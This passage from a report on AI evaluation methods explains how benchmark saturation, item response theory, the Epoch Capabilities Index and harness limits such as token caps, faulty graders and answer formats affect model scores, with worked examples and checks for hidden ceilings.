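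That count probably overstates the problem. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues replace n with √n in the standard error. Suppose the best model scores 90 percent and the fifth-best 88 percent on 10,000 questions. The gap is 4.5 ordinary standard errors, so it is almost certainly real, but the index is 0.82. The index also treats the best observed score as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish five models that tie at 50 percent because of a harness limit from five that have mastered the test.

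Akhtar and colleagues found no difference in saturation between benchmarks with public test questions and those with hidden ones. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks had hidden questions (8 in another copy of the paper), so this is weak evidence that hiding them doesn't help. Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age, which is more encouraging, but the groups differed so much in age that age may still explain part of the difference. Larger benchmarks were also less saturated, partly because the formula gives the same gap more weight when n is larger.

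### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory, which test designers developed for exams people take, also accounts for the difficulty of each task. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty b on the same scale. The chance that the model solves the task is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

A model has a 50 percent chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply that chance rises with ability. METR's time-horizon curve has the same form, with the logarithm of the time a human needs for the task as the difficulty. Evaluators normally estimate ability, difficulty and discrimination together, from a table of which models solved which tasks.

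One attempt at a task gives a²P(1 − P) units of information about θ. Adding this up over all tasks gives the total information I, and the standard error of θ is about 1/√I. For a test of 100 tasks that all have a = 1 and b = 0, the results are:

| Ability θ | Expected score | Standard error of the score | Standard error of θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 5.0 points | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 3.2 points | 0.31 |
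| 4 | 98.2% | 1.3 points | 0.75 |

As a model's score approaches 100 percent, its error bar narrows, but the score becomes a less precise estimate of the model's ability. Raising ability from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points to the expected score, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds only one. A narrow error bar around a score of 98 percent therefore doesn't mean that the test has measured the model well.

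Replacing some tasks with harder ones fixes this but makes estimates for less able models somewhat less precise. If half of the 100 tasks had a difficulty of 4 instead of 0, the standard error would be 0.27 for models with an ability of either 0 or 4.

An adaptive test needs far fewer tasks because it chooses them to suit each model. After every answer, the software updates its estimate of θ and picks an unused task of about that difficulty. With a = 1, 25 well-matched tasks give a standard error of 0.4. A fixed test would need about 350 tasks of difficulty 0 to measure a model of ability 4 that precisely. In practice, an adaptive test needs a few more than 25 tasks because it uses the first few to find the right level. It also needs a stock of tasks of known difficulty, and it can't measure a model that is far beyond the hardest of them.

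### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same kind of curve for whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Epoch AI gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. It then fits these numbers to existing results so that, apart from points for guessing,

score ≈ 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

The version that Epoch AI describes combines about 40 benchmarks and 200 models, with data up to November 2025. Many models have results on several benchmarks, so the fit can compare two models that were never tested on the same one. If a model has saturated an easy benchmark, its results on a harder one can still provide a useful estimate of its capability.

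The curve also shows how sensitive a benchmark is at each level. If a score s is uncertain by a small amount e, the capability it implies is uncertain by about

e/(α·s(1 − s)).

For the same uncertainty in the score, the estimate of capability is about five times as uncertain at a score of 95 percent as at 50 percent. In practice the factor is usually smaller, because scores near 100 percent vary less. The factor would be 2.3 if sampling error were the only noise.

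Epoch AI acknowledges that one number per model is a simplification. It can also be unclear what such a number measures. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the "capabilities" researchers extract from benchmark scores with standard statistical models often just reflect the size of the language model.

### Why data from one harness is not enough

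For detecting ceilings, the main limit of these methods is that a task blocked by the harness looks like a difficult task. Suppose the harness drops an early message that the model needs, and this makes the task harder by an amount d. The chance of success becomes

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b − d))).

Results from this harness can reveal only the sum b + d, so no statistical method can separate the task's difficulty from the difficulty the harness adds. In the invented test from the start of this report, the 20 tasks with faulty graders would appear hardest because no model passed them. If a harness puts one model at a disadvantage on every task, the fit will give that model a lower θ instead.

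Running a second harness shows the difference between the two values of d. But if both harnesses drop the same message, the difference is zero and the comparison doesn't reveal the problem.

Results from one harness can at least suggest which tasks to inspect. When strong models fail a task as often as weak ones, the task may be flawed, or it may require a skill that the other tasks don't test.

### Seven ways to check

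The easiest check is to count how many of each model's failures occurred when it reached a limit on tokens, steps, time or money. Yang and Hou (2026) did this in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* for 150 questions from the MATH benchmark, with a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer. Three Qwen models ran out of tokens before giving an answer in 49 of 450 attempts, and two DeepSeek models did so in 5 of 300. This never happened on 150 multiple-choice science questions.

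If a higher token limit only lets unfinished attempts continue, it can add at most 10.9 points to Qwen's maths score and 1.7 to DeepSeek's. The actual gain is often smaller. When Yang and Hou raised DeepSeek's token limit to 8,192, the models finished all five answers, but two were wrong. Yang and Hou didn't repeat the maths test for Qwen, so its gain is unknown.

If many runs fail because they reach a limit, that suggests a ceiling, especially if two models have the same score but one fails this way far more often. It doesn't prove there is a ceiling, because an agent that keeps repeating the same search would reach any limit. There can also be a ceiling when few runs fail this way, because a limit can affect a model before the model reaches it, for example by leading it to answer too early.

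The next check is to raise one limit at a time. If the score rises by clearly more than it varies between reruns, the limit was lowering the model's score. If two models were tied and one's score rises much more than the other's, the limit was hiding a difference between them. A score that doesn't rise is weaker evidence that the limit had no effect, because the new limit may still be too low. The same applies to a slope near zero at the cap in AISI's token tests.

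Two limits can also act together. If a task needs 60 steps and 500,000 tokens, and the harness allows 40 steps and 200,000 tokens, raising only one limit won't let the model finish. Evaluators should therefore also raise all the limits at once. If the score rises, they can lower the limits one by one to find which matter. They should keep the number of submissions fixed, since a larger budget can otherwise raise the score by allowing more guesses.

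An evaluator can test the setup without a model by running a known correct solution through the harness. If the solution fails, the harness or the grader is at fault. To test the limits the harness imposes as well, the evaluator has to replay the solution step by step, as a model would have to produce it, because handing the finished files to the grader tests only the grader. The shortest routes in *DetourBench* serve as known solutions for testing action limits.

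A grader that passes the developers' own solution may still be faulty, because developers often write the tests around that solution. Those tests may reject other correct solutions, as some in SWE-bench Verified did. It helps to also test the grader with a correct solution that someone else wrote, and with a wrong one that should fail.

Evaluators can also regrade models' answers. In Yang and Hou's maths test, simple matching rules put DeepSeek 7.9 points behind Qwen. Three other language models then regraded 70 of DeepSeek's 75 failures and 24 of Qwen's 77. Counting only the answers that all three accepted, DeepSeek was 6.9 points ahead.

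Yang and Hou warn that this reversal partly reflects which answers they regraded. They left out 53 Qwen failures, but 49 of those contained no answer to grade, and DeepSeek would still lead by 6 points even if the other four were correct. A bigger weakness is that nobody regraded the answers the rules had accepted, some of which may be wrong.

Changing the answer format shows whether models lose points for how they present their answers. If a shorter or simpler format helps one model much more than another, the original format was distorting the comparison. This test works only if the rest of the task stays the same. In Tower of Hanoi, asking for a program instead of a list of moves changed more than the format. A format with few possible answers also makes guessing easier.

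Swapping the harness can reveal obstacles that nobody thought to look for. If the gap between two models changes by much more than it does when the same harness is rerun, the harness affects the comparison, though the swap doesn't show which part of the harness is responsible. A higher score under the new harness may also mean that the harness is doing part of the task for the model, as the scaffold in ComtradeBench did.

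Finally, evaluators can add harder tasks. If two models tie at 97 percent on the old tasks and score 60 and 30 percent on the new ones, the old test was probably too easy to separate them. But the harder tasks may require a different skill, in which case the new gap is weak evidence that the old test hid a difference. Harder tasks are also often longer, so a token or step limit that didn't matter before may now lower the models' scores.

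### An invented pair with equal scores

Suppose models A and B each solve 120 of 200 tasks, or 60 percent. The harness allows 50 steps and 1 million tokens per task, and it accepts answers only in a strict file format. The logs show that 44 of A's 80 failures ended at the step limit, compared with 12 of B's. The evaluator then makes the following changes one after another, keeping each change in place for the next run:

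| Change | Tasks A solves | Tasks B solves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 120 |
| Step limit raised to 200 | 148 | 122 |
| Token budget raised to 5 million | 152 | 122 |
| Ten faulty graders repaired | 158 | 125 |
| Plain-text answers accepted | 159 | 141 |
| Different scaffold | 157 | 142 |

The step limit had hidden much of A's ability. The evaluator had to raise it to discover that a few of A's longer attempts also needed more tokens. The evaluator found the ten faulty graders by testing them with known solutions. The file format had mostly affected B, which had solved some tasks but saved its answers in the wrong format. Changing the scaffold affected scores no more than a rerun would.

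Before the scaffold change, A leads by 18 tasks, or 9 points, with a standard error of about 4 points. A is probably better, but how much better is uncertain. On 50 harder tasks, A solves 20 and B solves 14. That 12-point gap is similar to the 9-point gap on the original tasks, so a lack of hard tasks probably didn't cause the tie.

An evaluator who stopped as soon as the tie broke could have reached the wrong conclusion. After the grader repairs, A appears to lead by 16.5 points. If the evaluator had changed only the answer format, B would probably have appeared to lead by 7 or 8 points.

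A company whose software can read only the strict format should still use the 16.5-point gap, because B's formatting errors would cause failures in that software.

### Scores that are only lower bounds

When an evaluator can't raise a limit far enough to see where a model fails, the score is censored, meaning it is a lower bound on the true value.

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, report censored scores clearly. They asked 205 models to count the items in rows of identical items, such as "a, a, a", starting with one item and adding one at a time. A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it usually gives the exact number. They located it by finding the point that best divides the results into a stretch with more than half of the answers correct and one with fewer than half correct.

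Many models can run with reasoning on or off, and Dai and Fan measured these settings separately. In 256 of the 294 usable measurements, wrong answers showed where the model's capacity ended. The median of these capacities was 50 items, and the highest was 627. In the other 38, the model reached the output limit of 8,192 tokens, so Dai and Fan mark the capacity with "≥".

The mark affects which models a reader can compare. With reasoning on, GPT-5.6 Sol has a capacity of 96 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at least 264, so Sonnet 4.6 can count further. GLM-5.3 has a capacity of at least 58, so its capacity could be lower or higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

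A capacity known only as a lower bound also makes averages uncertain. Suppose five models have capacities of 30, 45, at least 60, 80 and 120. The median is between 60 and 80. Treating the third value as exactly 60 gives the lowest possible median, 60, and leaving the third model out gives 62.5. The mean is at least 67 but has no known upper limit.

The true value may not be far above the bound. Dai and Fan raised the output limit fourfold for 16 measurements that had reached it, and the measured capacities rose by a median of about 12 items. Ten of the 16 still reached the new limit, so their true capacities remain unknown.

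A low enough token limit can make the censored value badly misleading. In a side experiment with a limit of 128 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its counting in prose until it ran out of tokens. Its measured capacity was between 39 and 65, depending on the answer format, compared with between 320 and 424 under the usual limit. A reader who saw only the low numbers and no note about the limit would conclude that the model counts poorly.

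Evaluators can similarly report a pass rate as a range. In Yang and Hou's test, the matching rules accepted answers in 373 of Qwen's 450 attempts, and another 49 ran out of tokens. If a larger token budget changed only those 49 attempts, Qwen's score would be between 82.9 and 93.8 percent.

### When a plateau is real

Scores can also level off because the models have reached their own limits. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for such limits in the results of about 7,000 open models. For each benchmark, they estimated the score that only the best 2 percent of models of a given size exceed.

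For models with 13 billion parameters, this score rose from 3 to 94 percent on the hardest MATH questions between the earliest and latest models in the data. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15 to only 52 percent, and larger models kept a clear advantage. Zhang and colleagues conclude that model size still limits performance on knowledge tests.

Larger models scored above 52 percent on the same questions in the same harness, so the smaller models hadn't reached the test's score ceiling. Further training seems to help little on MMLU-Pro, where base models already score close to the best models developers have built from them. In mathematics, however, base models score far lower than the best models built from them.

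But the harness may still have lowered small models' scores more than large models' scores. In the prompt experiments by Aali and colleagues, a step-by-step prompt raised Qwen3 4B's MMLU-Pro score to 66.2 percent, 14 points above the estimated limit of 52 percent for models three times its size. That limit therefore describes what small models achieved under the leaderboard's setup, and a better prompt might raise it considerably. Testing several sizes of the same model family with the better prompt would show how much of the size advantage remains.

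The counting study provides better evidence of a real plateau, because Dai and Fan ruled out several limits in the setup. Most measurements ended when the model gave wrong answers, at row lengths far below the 3,000-item maximum. Turning on reasoning in 77 models increased token use by a median factor of 224 but left the median capacity unchanged. Asking for the number in words instead of digits made no consistent difference in the seven configurations that followed the instruction.

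The exact capacity depends on how the items look. Claude Sonnet 5 could count to 89 when commas separated the letters but only to 19 when section signs (§) did. Still, the models ranked in much the same order across 11 such variations, so the test measures a difference between them. Dai and Fan turned tools off, so the plateau applies only to counting without them. A model that can run code could count the items with a one-line program.
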